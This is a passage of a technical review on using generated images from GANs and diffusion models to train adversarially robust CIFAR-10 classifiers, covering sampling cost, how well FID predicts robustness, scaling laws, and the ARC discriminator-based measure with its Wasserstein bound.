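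The evidence on repetition is similarly limited. For most BigGAN and VDVAE images, the nearest neighbour was another image from the same generator. This could mean that the images are too similar to one another or that they are all far from real photographs, and the test cannot distinguish between these explanations. The second is consistent with VDVAE being an autoencoder, since autoencoders tend to produce blurred images. DDPM and StyleGAN2 differ by only 3 points on this measure.

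A generator can also repeat its training images. StyleGAN2 samples were slightly closer to the training set than to the test set, which Gowal and colleagues took as a sign of slight memorisation. DDPM samples showed almost no such difference. But when the researchers repeated the measurement with features from a different network, 31.20% of DDPM images were nearest to a training image and 26.39% to a test image. That gap is larger than the one StyleGAN2 showed in the first measurement. They do not report StyleGAN2 results for the second network, so there is no firm evidence that DDPM copies less than StyleGAN2 does.

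A WRN-28-10 trained on one million DDPM images and no real ones reached 58.43% robust accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set, compared with 54.44% when trained on the real training set. Its accuracy was 5.74 points higher on new DDPM images than on the test set, whereas the gap was more than 50 points for the classifier trained on BigGAN images. Gowal and colleagues suggest that BigGAN images are so easy to classify because they lack variety. Another possible reason is that the researchers kept only the BigGAN images that a classifier scored highest, which would make any set easier to classify.

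Sehwag and colleagues attribute the advantage to DDPM images being closer to real photographs. They trained networks to tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbed both. The networks could barely distinguish DDPM images from real ones even at very small perturbation budgets, but could still recognise StyleGAN images at larger ones. Unlike the neighbour statistics, this test clearly separates DDPM from StyleGAN. However, it does not show which feature of the images makes the difference. A gap in variety and a faint visual trace of the generator could both contribute.

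All of this evidence is correlational. Neither group ran an experiment that could narrow down the cause, such as removing some kinds of image from a DDPM set while keeping the number of images the same, and measuring how much robustness is lost.

### Other differences between the generators

Gowal and colleagues filtered the BigGAN and VDVAE images but, by their description, not those from StyleGAN2 and DDPM. The earlier version of the paper, by Rebuffi and colleagues, leaves some doubt about the DDPM images. It reports the same 60.73% robust accuracy for them but an FID of 6.84, while the later paper reports 3.15. The two FIDs must belong to different sets of images, and it is unclear which set the classifier was trained on.

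The generators also differ in age and origin. BigGAN dates from 2018, and Gowal and colleagues trained it themselves but downloaded the other three models. StyleGAN2 and DDPM both date from 2020, so they are the fairest pair for comparing GANs with diffusion models. VDVAE is the only autoencoder in either comparison, so its weak result may reflect that model more than autoencoders in general.

A GAN also needs much less computing time per image than a DDPM. Neither group controlled for this, for example by comparing a small DDPM set with a much larger StyleGAN set that took as long to produce.

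The 2021 comparisons do not include autoregressive generators (which build an image piece by piece), diffusion models designed to work in a few steps, or text-to-image models, so their ranking does not cover these types. Using a text-to-image model would also break the rule that the generator learns only from the original training set.

### Newer diffusion models and their training data

Later diffusion models have improved on DDPM. *Better Diffusion Models Further Improve Adversarial Training* (Wang, Pang and colleagues, 2023) uses EDM images instead of DDPM images, with almost the same training procedure as Rebuffi and colleagues. With one million EDM images, a WRN-28-10 reached 63.35% (±0.12 over five runs) on CIFAR-10, compared with 60.73% for DDPM. The improvement was larger on CIFAR-100, where the same network reached 35.65%, compared with 31.40% in earlier work by Pang and colleagues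 that used DDPM images and the same batch size and number of epochs.

Class labels and filtering, as well as the newer model, could have contributed to this improvement. Wang and colleagues asked EDM for images of a given class and kept the 20% that a classifier scored highest, whereas the DDPM images were generated without a requested class. The comparison therefore supports the whole EDM procedure but does not isolate the effect of the generator.

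The photographs used to train a generator can matter more than the choice of model. Wang and colleagues showed this on TinyImageNet, a subset of ImageNet with 200 classes. Robust accuracy was 21.56% without generated images and 23.40% with images from an EDM trained on TinyImageNet alone. It rose to 31.30% with images of the same 200 classes from an EDM trained on all of ImageNet. Images from a DDPM also trained on ImageNet gave 26.66%, so this older model did better than the EDM trained on fewer photographs. The real-data share and the length of training also varied between these runs, but the difference is large. Anyone comparing two sets of generated images should first check whether both generators were trained on the same photographs.

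### Sampling cost

Sehwag and colleagues needed 23.8 hours to generate one million CIFAR-10 images with DDPM, using 250 steps per image on four RTX 2080 Ti graphics cards. At that rate, 10 million images would take about ten days, and the 100 million in the largest experiment by Gowal and colleagues would take more than three months. Larger ImageNet images, at 64×64 pixels, took about eleven times as long each, or 26.1 hours for 100,000.

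EDM cut the number of sampling steps to about 20. If each step took as long as a DDPM step, one million CIFAR-10 images would need about two hours on the same cards. The actual saving depends on the network's size and how often each step runs it. Faster sampling made much larger sets practical, and Wang and colleagues used up to 50 million EDM images. The saving is limited because EDM's image quality falls sharply when the number of steps drops from ten to five.

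GANs still generate images faster than diffusion models. When Sehwag and colleagues studied how robustness changes with up to 10 million generated images, they chose StyleGAN over DDPM because it was much faster. But using more GAN images may not make up for their lower value. In Sehwag and colleagues' comparison, ten million StyleGAN images brought no gain on CIFAR-10, while Gowal and colleagues gained 6.29 points from one million DDPM images.

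The diffusion sampler by Ouyang and colleagues is meant to make each image more useful for robust training, so that fewer images are needed.

Gowal and colleagues published their generated datasets for CIFAR-10, so others can use them without generating the images again. A new dataset usually requires training a generator first. Gowal and colleagues did this for CIFAR-100 and for SVHN, a collection of house-number photographs, and the resulting DDPM images raised the robust accuracy of a WRN-28-10 by 2.48 and 4.07 points, respectively.

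## Judging a generator by image-quality scores such as FID

The most direct way to judge a generator is to train a robust classifier on its images, but this is slow. At the speed Wang and colleagues report, training a WRN-28-10 for the equivalent of 400 passes through CIFAR-10 takes about 23 hours on four A100 GPUs. An image-quality score usually needs only 50,000 generated images, which EDM can produce on the same GPUs in under seven minutes. If such a score predicted robust accuracy, it would save hours of computing time.

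FID, the most common score, tracks robust accuracy closely when only the sampling settings of a diffusion model change, but it has been much less reliable for choosing between different kinds of generator.

### How the scores work

Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which Heusel and colleagues introduced in 2017, compares real and generated images through the Inception network, a classifier that learned from ImageNet photographs. The calculation has three steps:

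1. Pass both sets of images through Inception and record 2,048 feature values for each image, taken just before the network's final classification.
2. Compute the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of these features, separately for the real images (r) and the generated ones (g).
3. Compute the distance between the two Gaussian distributions that have these means and covariances:

$$\mathrm{FID}=\lVert\mu_r-\mu_g\rVert^2+\mathrm{Tr}\Big(\Sigma_r+\Sigma_g-2(\Sigma_r\Sigma_g)^{1/2}\Big)$$

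The first term grows when the average features differ, and the second grows when the features vary in different ways. Tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. With a single feature, the formula reduces to the squared difference between the means plus the squared difference between the standard deviations.

FID compares the means and covariances of Inception features, not of colour values. The blurred Gaussian samples reproduce the average colour values of each class and most of their covariance, but their FID is 117.62 because their Inception features are very different from those of photographs.

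The Inception Score (IS) uses generated images only. Inception gives each image x a probability p(y|x) for every class y, and p(y) is the average of these probabilities over all the images. The score is

$$\mathrm{IS}=\exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x)\,\Vert\,p(y)\big)\big]\Big)$$

KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how much one set of probabilities differs from another. The score is high when Inception gives one class a high probability for each image and that class varies across images.

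The pixel nearest-neighbour distance (1-NN) is the average distance, in pixel colour values, from each generated image to the most similar real image. Lower values are supposed to be better.

### Poor training images with good scores

Researchers usually compute FID against the training images, so a generator that memorises them scores almost perfectly. If it returned each training image exactly once, its FID and 1-NN distance would both be zero, but these copies would not improve robustness.

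Something similar happens with mixup, which blends pairs of training images. Gowal and colleagues measured an FID of 7.71 for mixup images, and for 90.34% of them the nearest neighbour was a training image. By FID, they are better than images from BigGAN (13.78) and VDVAE (26.44). But earlier work found that mixup did not improve robust accuracy beyond ordinary flips and crops with early stopping, while the BigGAN and VDVAE images brought small gains.

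FID also depends only on the means and covariances of image features. Suppose a feature equals −1 for half of the real images and 1 for the other half, while its values for the generated images follow a Gaussian with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The FID for this feature is zero, although many generated images have values near 0 and no real image does.

FID, IS and 1-NN distance do not use the labels of the generated images. Shuffling the labels of a good set would leave all three scores unchanged but make the set useless for training.

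IS and 1-NN can also miss a severe lack of variety. A generator that produced only ten pictures, all equally often, would have an IS of 10 if Inception confidently assigned each one to a different class. StyleGAN2 scores about the same. A generator that always returned the same training image would have a perfect 1-NN distance. FID penalises this failure because the features of identical images do not vary.

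### Seven generators without real images

Sehwag and colleagues tested how well these scores predict transferred robust accuracy. They drew one million images from each of seven generators, adversarially trained a ResNet-18 on each set without any real images, and attacked the classifiers on the CIFAR-10 test set. DDPM is a diffusion model and the other six generators are GANs. The last three in the table are versions of BigGAN. "Requested" labels are the classes the user asked the generator for, and "classifier" means a separate network labelled the images.

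| Generator | Labels | Transferred robust accuracy | FID | FID, CIFAR-10 features | IS | 1-NN |
|---|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| DDPM | classifier | 53.1% | 3.17 | 0.90 | 9.46 | 9.34 |
| StyleGAN | requested | 45.0% | 2.92 | 0.55 | 10.24 | 9.42 |
| WGAN-ALP | classifier | 43.5% | 12.96 | 5.84 | 8.34 | 10.10 |
| E2GAN | classifier | 39.6% | 11.26 | 4.52 | 8.51 | 8.96 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | requested | 33.7% | 4.30 | 0.96 | 9.17 | 9.84 |
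| NDA | requested | 33.4% | 12.61 | 0.78 | 8.47 | 9.72 |
| DiffBigGAN | requested | 32.4% | 4.61 | 0.64 | 9.16 | 9.73 |

The reported figure for a ResNet-18 trained on the 50,000 real images is 48.7%, so only the DDPM images were better training data than the real ones.

Spearman's rank correlation shows how well a score orders the generators. It is 1 for a perfect order, −1 for a reversed one, and close to 0 on average for a random one. If d is the difference between a generator's two ranks and n is the number of generators, then

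$$\rho=1-\frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

The Spearman correlation between the generators' FID and robust accuracy ranks is about 0.43. In table order, the generators rank 1 to 7 by robust accuracy and 2, 1, 7, 5, 3, 6, 4 by FID. The squared rank differences add up to 32, so the correlation is 1 − 192/336. IS gives the same ranks as FID, and 1-NN has a slightly lower correlation of 0.36.

Sehwag and colleagues measured the mismatch more simply, as the average number of places by which a score misranks a generator. The average was 1.7 for FID and IS and 2.0 for 1-NN, while a random order would average 2.3. Their own measure, based on how well a network can tell real from generated images under attack, ranked all seven generators correctly.

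The ranking got worse when Sehwag and colleagues computed FID with features from a classifier trained on CIFAR-10. They tried this because Inception was trained on ImageNet, whose images are much larger and show different things, which could have explained the poor result. With the new features, the ranks are 4, 1, 7, 6, 5, 3, 2, the squared differences add up to 64, and the correlation is about −0.14. One possible reason is that a network trained only to separate ten classes discards image details that do not help with that task, even if they matter for robustness.

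### How much seven generators can show

A correlation of 0.43 across seven generators is weak evidence either way. Seven items can be ordered in 5,040 ways, and about 18% of these orders would give a correlation at least as high. A rough 95% confidence interval runs from −0.5 to 0.9, so the score could be useless or very good. The result also depends heavily on single generators. Removing only WGAN-ALP would raise the correlation to 0.66, while removing only DDPM or only StyleGAN would lower it to 0.14.

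The size of FID's errors is more informative than the correlation. WGAN-ALP images have almost three times the FID of DiffBigGAN images, but training on them gave 11.1 points higher robust accuracy. StyleGAN has a slightly better FID than DDPM, but its images gave 8.1 points lower robust accuracy. Sehwag and colleagues do not report the spread between repeated training runs, but it is probably much smaller than these gaps. The differences among the three BigGAN versions are much smaller and could be due to chance.

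Labels may explain part of the mismatch. FID puts 8 of the 21 possible pairs of generators in the wrong order. In 12 of the pairs, one generator's labels came from a classifier and the other's were the requested classes. FID gets 6 of these wrong, which is no better than chance. It gets only 2 wrong among the 9 pairs with the same type of label. If the BigGAN versions often produce images that do not match the requested class, the training sets made from them contain wrong labels that FID cannot detect. Sehwag and colleagues did not relabel the GAN images with their classifier, which would have tested this.

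The mismatch also appears without adversarial training. Sehwag and colleagues trained ordinary classifiers on the seven sets and measured their accuracy on unmodified test images. The rank correlation between FID and this clean accuracy was even lower, at about 0.21. However, the choice of generator mattered less for clean accuracy, which ranged from 84.9% to 94.8%, a spread of 10 points compared with 21 for robust accuracy.

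### Five generators mixed with real images

FID does better in the comparison by Gowal and colleagues, where the classifiers also trained on real images.

| Generator | FID | IS | Robust accuracy |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Gaussian fit | 117.62 | 3.64 | 55.37% |
| VDVAE | 26.44 | 6.88 | 55.51% |
| BigGAN | 13.78 | 9.73 | 55.99% |
| StyleGAN2 | 2.57 | 10.04 | 58.17% |
| DDPM | 3.15 | 9.50 | 60.73% |

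The FID ranking has only one error, which is placing StyleGAN2 above DDPM. The squared rank differences sum to 2, so the rank correlation is 1 − 12/120 = 0.9. The IS ranking places both StyleGAN2 and BigGAN above DDPM, and its correlation is 0.7.

With five generators, 5 of the 120 possible orders give a correlation of at least 0.9, so a score unrelated to robustness would do this well about 4% of the time. The test is also easy, because the FIDs range from 2.57 to 117.62 and the difference between Gaussian blurs and StyleGAN2 images is obvious without a score. FID misorders only one pair, but those are the two generators that someone would have had to choose between in 2021, and picking the one with the lower FID would have lowered robust accuracy by 2.56 points.

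Differences in FID are also a poor guide to the size of the gain in robust accuracy. Replacing Gaussian samples with VDVAE images lowers FID by 91 but raises robust accuracy by only 0.14 points, less than the spread between training runs.

### Changing the sampling of one diffusion model

Wang and colleagues found a much closer relationship when they changed only how they sampled from a trained EDM. For each number of sampling steps, they generated 5 million images, kept the one million that a classifier scored highest, and trained a WRN-28-10 on these together with the real CIFAR-10 images. The table shows their results for images of requested classes. The last column gives the time to generate 5 million images on four A100 GPUs.

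| Sampling steps | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---:|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| 5 | 35.54 | 88.92% | 57.78% | 2.59 |
| 10 | 2.477 | 90.96% | 62.81% | 5.37 |
| 15 | 1.848 | 91.05% | 63.24% | 8.13 |
| 20 | 1.824 | 91.12% | 63.35% | 10.92 |
| 25 | 1.843 | 91.07% | 63.31% | 13.72 |
| 30 | 1.861 | 91.10% | 63.25% | 16.47 |
| 35 | 1.874 | 91.01% | 63.13% | 19.26 |
| 40 | 1.883 | 91.03% | 63.03% | 22.03 |

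FID ranks the eight settings in almost the same order as robust accuracy does, with a rank correlation of 0.98. Only 15 and 30 steps are swapped, and their robust accuracies differ by 0.01 points. When Wang and colleagues repeated the experiment without requesting classes, the correlation was 0.93, and 20 steps again gave both the lowest FID and the highest robust accuracy.

This agreement is partly luck. From 15 steps upwards, robust accuracy varies by only 0.32 points, while five identical training runs in the same study had a spread of ±0.12. Using very few steps clearly does harm, with robust accuracy more than 5 points lower at five steps than at ten. Above 15 steps, the choice hardly affects robustness, but 40 steps take almost three times as long as 15.

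A plain PGD attack with 40 steps reduced the five-step classifier's accuracy to 57.33%, below its accuracy under AutoAttack, which is normally the stronger test. Its true robust accuracy is therefore somewhat lower than the table shows, and the gap between five and ten steps is wider.

Wang and colleagues also changed the sampling method while keeping the network fixed, using a diffusion network that Song and colleagues released in 2021. Its original sampler removes noise with Euler's method, which runs the network once per step. EDM's sampler uses Heun's method, which runs the network twice per step to follow the path from noise to image more accurately. To keep the comparison fair, they gave Euler's method twice as many steps.

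| Sampler | FID | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy | Hours |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Euler's method | 10.06 | 86.97% | 60.53% | 3.75 |
| Heun's method with EDM's time steps | 4.03 | 87.82% | 61.29% | 3.62 |
| The same with EDM's noise schedule | 2.98 | 88.09% | 61.46% | 3.62 |

The better sampler therefore added 0.93 points of robust accuracy without more computing time or retraining of the generator. Wang and colleagues also compared two versions of EDM with different network designs and noise processes. The two versions had nearly the same FID (1.824 and 1.832) and led to nearly the same robust accuracy (63.35% and 63.29%).

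### A scaling law that includes FID

Bartoldson and colleagues included FID in a formula that predicts how well a robust classifier performs. They trained WideResNets of eight sizes, from 6 million to 316 million parameters, on seven sets of generated CIFAR-10 images and no real ones. Five sets came from EDM with different numbers of steps. The other two came from PFGM++, a close relative of diffusion models, and from Discriminator Guidance, which uses a discriminator to correct a diffusion model while it samples.

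| Generator | Sampling steps | FID |
|---|---:|---:|
| EDM | 5 | 35.54 |
| EDM | 6 | 14.26 |
| EDM | 7 | 6.79 |
| EDM | 10 | 2.48 |
| EDM | 20 | 1.82 |
| PFGM++ | 18 | 1.76 |
| Discriminator Guidance | 20 | 1.65 |

The sets contained up to 100 million images, and each classifier saw almost every image only once. This separates the benefit of new images from the benefit of training longer on the same ones.

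Their formula predicts the loss L on attacked test images from the number of parameters N, the number of training images D, and the image quality, which they define as 1/FID. Written directly in terms of FID, it is

$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\frac{B\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\zeta}}{D^{\beta}}+E\,(1+\mathrm{FID})^{\varepsilon}$$

In this formula, ε is a fitted exponent, not the perturbation budget. The first term shrinks as the classifier grows, and the second shrinks as the number of images grows. The third depends on neither, so it is the loss that would remain with unlimited images and an unlimited network. FID appears in the second and third terms, so worse images change how much a larger set helps and also raise this remaining loss.

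Bartoldson and colleagues first fitted A, B, E, α and β to 40 training runs on Discriminator Guidance images. They then kept these values fixed and fitted the two FID exponents using EDM images generated with 7, 10 and 20 steps. The formula accurately predicted the loss for two image sets they had left out of the fit, PFGM++ and six-step EDM. Six-step EDM is a demanding test because its FID of 14.26 is more than twice the highest FID used in the fit.

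The fitted floor is 0.56 for PFGM++ images and 0.48 for hypothetical images with an FID of zero. These two values give an ε of about 0.15. With that ε, increasing FID from 1.76 to 10 would raise the floor by about another 23%.

The formula fitted poorly when Bartoldson and colleagues included five-step EDM, whose FID is 35.54. They therefore tried a second formula, in which poor images limit the benefit of adding more:

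$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}+\left(\frac{B}{D}+(Q\cdot\mathrm{FID})^{\kappa/\beta}\right)^{\beta}+E+\varepsilon\log(1+\mathrm{FID})$$

As D grows, B/D approaches zero but the term next to it stays the same, so further images eventually bring almost no benefit. This happens sooner when FID is high. With this change, one set of fitted constants described all seven image sets. The two formulas make similar predictions for very large training runs. With 10^25 arithmetic operations, reducing FID from 1.76 to zero would lower the loss from 0.61 to 0.53 under the first formula and from 0.63 to 0.56 under the second.

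Image quality also affects how best to divide extra compute between a larger classifier and more images. In a separate analysis of the best runs at each level of compute, Bartoldson and colleagues estimated that, with five-step EDM images, ten times the compute is best used for a network 5.4 times as large and 1.9 times as many images. With PFGM++ images, the figures are 3.6 and 2.7. These estimates favor putting a larger share of extra compute into the classifier when the images are poor.

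The predictions for an FID of zero need care because zero represents unlimited perfect images in the formula, but a generator that had memorised the training set would also have an FID near zero and would supply no new images. The law holds for the kind of generator it was fitted to. Five of the seven image sets differ only in the number of EDM steps, and the two from other generators have almost the same FID as 20-step EDM. None of the sets came from a GAN or autoencoder.

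### Why FID works in one case and not in the other

The two groups of results are compatible if the same FID means different things for different kinds of generator. Comparing the results of Wang et al. and Gowal et al. supports this. Both trained a WRN-28-10 with one million generated images for the same number of epochs, and their classifiers trained without generated images were about equally robust, at 54.37% and 54.44%.

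Images from the 2021 diffusion network with Euler's method have a worse FID than StyleGAN2 images (10.06 versus 2.57) but led to higher robust accuracy (60.53% versus 58.17%). Even the five-step EDM images, with an FID of 35.54, did better than BigGAN images with an FID of 13.78. The studies differ in batch size and in the share of real images, and Wang and colleagues filtered their samples, which may have helped. But these differences would have to account for several percentage points of robust accuracy for the results to match the FID ranking.

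A likely explanation is that changing the number of steps mainly alters how accurately the sampler turns noise into an image. The trained network stays the same, so FID measures how serious a single kind of flaw is. GANs and diffusion models have different flaws, such as missing kinds of image or faint traces of the generator, and FID combines them into one number. Two generators can therefore have the same FID because of different flaws, only one of which matters much for robustness. Nobody has tested this explanation directly, for example by creating each kind of flaw separately in image sets with equal FID.

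Even among EDM images, a lower FID may not lead to higher robust accuracy when the images are labelled differently. Images generated in 10 steps for requested classes had a worse FID than images generated in 20 steps and labelled by a classifier (2.477 against 1.963), but they led to slightly higher robust accuracy (62.81% against 62.45%).

The benefit of a lower FID also depends on the dataset. EDM images have an FID about 3.5 lower than DDPM images on both CIFAR-100 and SVHN, but robust accuracy with the EDM images was 4.25 points higher on CIFAR-100 and only 0.95 points higher on SVHN.

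### Precision, recall and coverage

A common criticism of FID is that it combines realism and variety in one number. Precision and recall measure them separately. Precision is the share of generated images that lie close to real images in a feature space, and recall is the share of real images that lie close to generated ones. A GAN that produced convincing but repetitive images would have high precision and low recall. The difference should matter for robust training, where a narrow set of images adds little, but none of the comparisons above reports precision or recall alongside robust accuracy.

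The closest evidence comes from the coverage statistic of Gowal and colleagues, which resembles recall. Unlike FID, it ranks DDPM above StyleGAN2, but only slightly, and they warn that distances between Inception features are inaccurate.

### Using FID to prepare a set

FID is most useful for setting the sampler and number of steps once a diffusion model has been chosen. The right setting has to be found separately for each dataset. With five steps, EDM had an FID of 24.5 on CIFAR-100 but 125.8 on SVHN. With ten steps, the FIDs were 3.1 and 5.5. Both datasets had their lowest FID at 25 steps.

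Small differences between published FIDs mean little. For DDPM on CIFAR-10, Gowal and colleagues report 3.15, Sehwag and colleagues 3.17, and Wang and colleagues 3.28. For StyleGAN, the first two groups report 2.57 and 2.92, possibly for different versions of the model. FID also tends to be higher when computed from fewer images. Anyone comparing two sets should therefore compute both FIDs with the same program, the same real images and the same number of samples.

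A short adversarial training run is safer than FID for choosing between a GAN and a diffusion model, or between two image sets with different kinds of labels. Sehwag and colleagues found a 21-point difference between the best and worst generators using a ResNet-18, which has only 11 million parameters, compared with 36 million for a WRN-28-10.

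## Judging a generator by its distance from the real data

FID ranked StyleGAN ahead of DDPM, although classifiers trained on DDPM images were far more robust. To find a better score, Sehwag and colleagues proved that when a classifier learns from generated images and then has to classify real ones, the robustness it loses is at most a certain distance between the two distributions. This distance is very hard to compute for images, so they replaced it with ARC, a measure of how well a network can tell real images from generated ones while an attacker perturbs both. ARC ranked all seven of their generators correctly. However, the proof does not explain this success, and computing ARC can take longer than training a classifier on the images to test them directly.

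### Average robustness

The theory uses average robustness, the mean distance from an image to the classifier's nearest error. This is a distance, not an accuracy. For a classifier f and images x with correct labels y, it is

$$R(f,D)=\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D}\Big[\inf_{x':\,f(x')\neq y} d(x,x')\Big]$$

The distance d can be the L-infinity or the L2 norm of the difference between two images. An image that f already misclassifies contributes zero.

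A classifier can have higher average robustness than another and still do worse at a fixed budget. Suppose classifier A's nearest error is 9/255 away from every test image. Classifier B gets half the images wrong without any attack, but its nearest error is 20/255 away from each of the others. B's average robustness is higher, at 10/255 versus 9/255, but with a budget of 8/255, A's robust accuracy is 100% and B's is 50%.

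Let S be a finite training set drawn from the generator's distribution D̂. Average robustness on real data then splits into three parts:

$$R(f,D)=\underbrace{R(f,S)}_{\text{on the training samples}}+\underbrace{\big[R(f,\hat D)-R(f,S)\big]}_{\text{generalisation}}+\underbrace{\big[R(f,D)-R(f,\hat D)\big]}_{\text{distribution shift}}$$

The generalisation penalty and the distribution-shift penalty are the sizes of the two bracketed terms, averaged over possible training sets. The bound limits the distribution-shift penalty, which drawing more samples does not remove.

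### The conditional Wasserstein bound

The bound uses the conditional Wasserstein distance. For each class, consider every way of pairing real images with generated ones that uses up both distributions completely. The Wasserstein distance of the class is the average distance between partners under the cheapest pairing, and the conditional version averages this over the classes:

$$W(D,\hat D)=\mathbb{E}_{y}\Big[\inf_{J\in\mathcal{J}_y}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,\hat x)\sim J}\,d(x,\hat x)\Big]$$

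Here 𝒥_y is the set of all pairings for class y. For example, if two real images of a class are at positions 1 and 3 on a line and two generated ones are at 2 and 5, pairing 1 with 2 and 3 with 5 gives an average gap of 1.5. The other pairing gives 2.5, so the distance is the smaller average, 1.5.

Sehwag and colleagues proved that if the classes occur in the same proportions in both distributions, then every classifier satisfies

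$$\big|R(f,D)-R(f,\hat D)\big|\;\le\;W(D,\hat D).$$

The proof needs little more than the triangle inequality:

1. Take the cheapest pairing and pick any pair from it, a real image x and a generated image x̂, both of class y.
2. Let x′ be the nearest image to x̂ that f does not assign to y. Because x also belongs to class y, x′ is an error for x too.
3. The distance from x to x′ is at most d(x, x̂) + d(x̂, x′). The nearest error to x is therefore at most d(x, x̂) farther away than the nearest error to x̂.
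4. Averaging over all pairs gives R(f, D) ≤ R(f, D̂) + W.
5. Exchanging the roles of x and x̂ gives R(f, D̂) ≤ R(f, D) + W, which completes the proof.

Step 2 would fail if the two partners had different labels, which is why the distance has to pair images class by class.

For a given classifier, no smaller bound holds in general. Suppose a generator's images are the real images, each moved a quarter of the way towards its nearest error. Each image's distance to that error shrinks by exactly as much as the image moved, so the two sides of the inequality are equal. But this distribution is constructed to harm one classifier. Sehwag and colleagues leave open whether some training method always loses much less than the bound allows.

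Adding real images lowers the bound. If a share p of the training distribution is real, the penalty is at most (1 − p)W, which is 0.6W when p = 0.4.

They also checked the theorem on artificial data with ten classes, each a 128-dimensional Gaussian. After training a small network robustly, they shifted the means and covariances and measured how much the network's average robustness changed. The change stayed below the theorem's bound. For this check they used the Wasserstein-2 distance, which is based on squared distances, is never smaller than W, and has an exact formula for Gaussians.

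FID is the square of the same Wasserstein-2 distance, but computed between Gaussians fitted to the Inception features of real and generated images, with all classes pooled. The bound uses a separate distance for each class, measured on pixel values because the attacker's budget limits changes to pixels. A low FID therefore does not imply a small W.

### Whether the bound has force for photographs

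The theorem guarantees some robustness on real images only if W is smaller than the classifier's average robustness on generated ones. If that robustness is 12/255 and W is 15/255, the guaranteed minimum on real images is −3/255, which every classifier exceeds. For the guarantee to be useful in the L-infinity norm, it must be possible to pair generated images with real ones so that most pairs differ by at most a few steps of 1/255 in any of the 3,072 colour values.

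The guarantee is even weaker when stated as robust accuracy. The pairing argument also gives a bound of this kind, although Sehwag and colleagues do not derive it. Let A_ε be robust accuracy at budget ε. If a generated image has no error within ε + t and its real partner is at most t away, then the real image has no error within ε. At most a share W/t of the pairs can be farther apart than t, so

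$$A_\varepsilon(D)\;\ge\;A_{\varepsilon+t}(\hat D)-\frac{W}{t}.$$

Suppose W is as small as 1/255, and choose t = 4/255. Robust accuracy on real images at 8/255 is then at least the robust accuracy on generated images at 12/255, minus 25 percentage points. A classifier usually loses a lot of accuracy when the budget grows by half, so the guaranteed accuracy would be far below what researchers measure.

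Estimating W from samples is also impractical. The average pixel distance from a DDPM image to the nearest real image is 9.34. If this is an L2 distance on a scale from 0 to 1 (it is too large to be L-infinity), it is almost 19 times the usual L2 budget of 0.5. But a perfect generator would also have a large value, because a new photograph is rarely a near copy of one of the 50,000 in the training set. In d dimensions, the error of a Wasserstein estimate from n samples typically shrinks only like n^(−1/d), so halving it takes about 2^d times as many images. This is infeasible even if photographs vary along far fewer than 3,072 dimensions.

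### Robust discriminators and ARC

A simpler way to compare two sets of images is to train a discriminator to tell them apart, as in a GAN. If it performs no better than chance, the sets must be similar. But an ordinary discriminator is too good at this task to be informative. A ResNet-18 distinguished DDPM images from real ones with 98.3% accuracy, and its accuracy for the six GANs was between 99.6% and 99.9%.

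Such a discriminator can rely on any consistent difference between real and generated images, however small. If a generator made perfect images except that one colour value was always off by a small fixed amount, a discriminator could learn to detect the error, even though it would hardly affect a robust classifier. An attacker could hide the difference by moving each real image and its generated partner to the midpoint between them. Sehwag and colleagues therefore perturb both kinds of image and measure how quickly the discriminator's accuracy falls as the allowed perturbation grows.

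A robust discriminator σ has to answer correctly for every perturbation within the budget. Its accuracy is

$$Q_\varepsilon(\sigma)=\tfrac12\Pr_{x\sim D}\big[\sigma(x+\delta)=\text{real for all }\delta\in\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon\big]+\tfrac12\Pr_{\hat x\sim\hat D}\big[\sigma(\hat x+\delta)=\text{generated for all }\delta\in\mathcal{S}_\varepsilon\big].$$

Let Q*_ε be the highest accuracy that any discriminator can reach at budget ε. It is never below 50%, because a discriminator that always answers "real" is right about half of the images. ARC is the area between the curve of Q*_ε and the 50% line:

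$$\mathrm{ARC}(D,\hat D)=\int_0^\infty\big(Q^*_\varepsilon-\tfrac12\big)\,d\varepsilon$$

ARC can't be larger than a quarter of the conditional Wasserstein distance. To see why, take the cheapest pairing again. When two partners are at most 2ε apart, the attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. The discriminator then receives the same image in both cases and can be right about only one of them. When partners are farther apart, it may be right about both. Its accuracy is therefore at most

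$$Q^*_\varepsilon\;\le\;\tfrac12+\tfrac12\Pr\big[d(x,\hat x)>2\varepsilon\big].$$

Integrating over ε gives ARC ≤ W/4, because the integral of Pr[d > t] over all t is the average distance. One factor of two in the denominator arises because accuracy can exceed chance by at most 1/2, and the other because both images move.

ARC is exactly a quarter of the distance W when, for example, a class's real images are spread evenly over a sphere of radius 1 and its generated images over a sphere of radius 1.4 with the same centre. The pairing that moves points the least moves each one straight outwards by 0.4, so W = 0.4. The best discriminator has its boundary at radius 1.2. It is always right when the budget is below 0.2 and no better than chance above that, so ARC is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1.

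To estimate ARC for a real generator, Sehwag and colleagues followed these steps:

1. Draw one million generated images and set aside 10,000 of them, to match the 10,000 CIFAR-10 test images.
2. Choose a series of perturbation budgets.
3. For each budget, adversarially train a ResNet-18 to separate the remaining generated images from the real training images.
4. Attack this discriminator at the same budget on the held-out images and record its accuracy.
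5. Repeat the experiment three times and combine the results.
6. Subtract 50% from each accuracy and compute the area under the curve with the trapezoid rule.

The estimate can be lower than the true ARC because the trained network may be worse than the best possible discriminator. It can also be higher, because a weak attack may miss perturbations that would fool the discriminator.

### How ARC ranks the seven generators

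The table lists the generators from best to worst by transferred robust accuracy. The middle columns give the accuracy, without any attack, of ordinary discriminators. The two-layer network has 16 filters in one layer and 32 in the other.

| Generator | Two-layer network | ResNet-18 | ARC |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| DDPM | 59.1% | 98.3% | 0.06 |
| StyleGAN | 94.3% | 99.9% | 0.32 |
| WGAN-ALP | 99.1% | 99.9% | 1.09 |
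| E2GAN | 97.3% | 99.9% | 1.19 |
| DiffCrBigGAN | 92.2% | 99.6% | 1.30 |
| NDA | 95.4% | 99.9% | 1.43 |
| DiffBigGAN | 97.7% | 99.9% | 1.55 |

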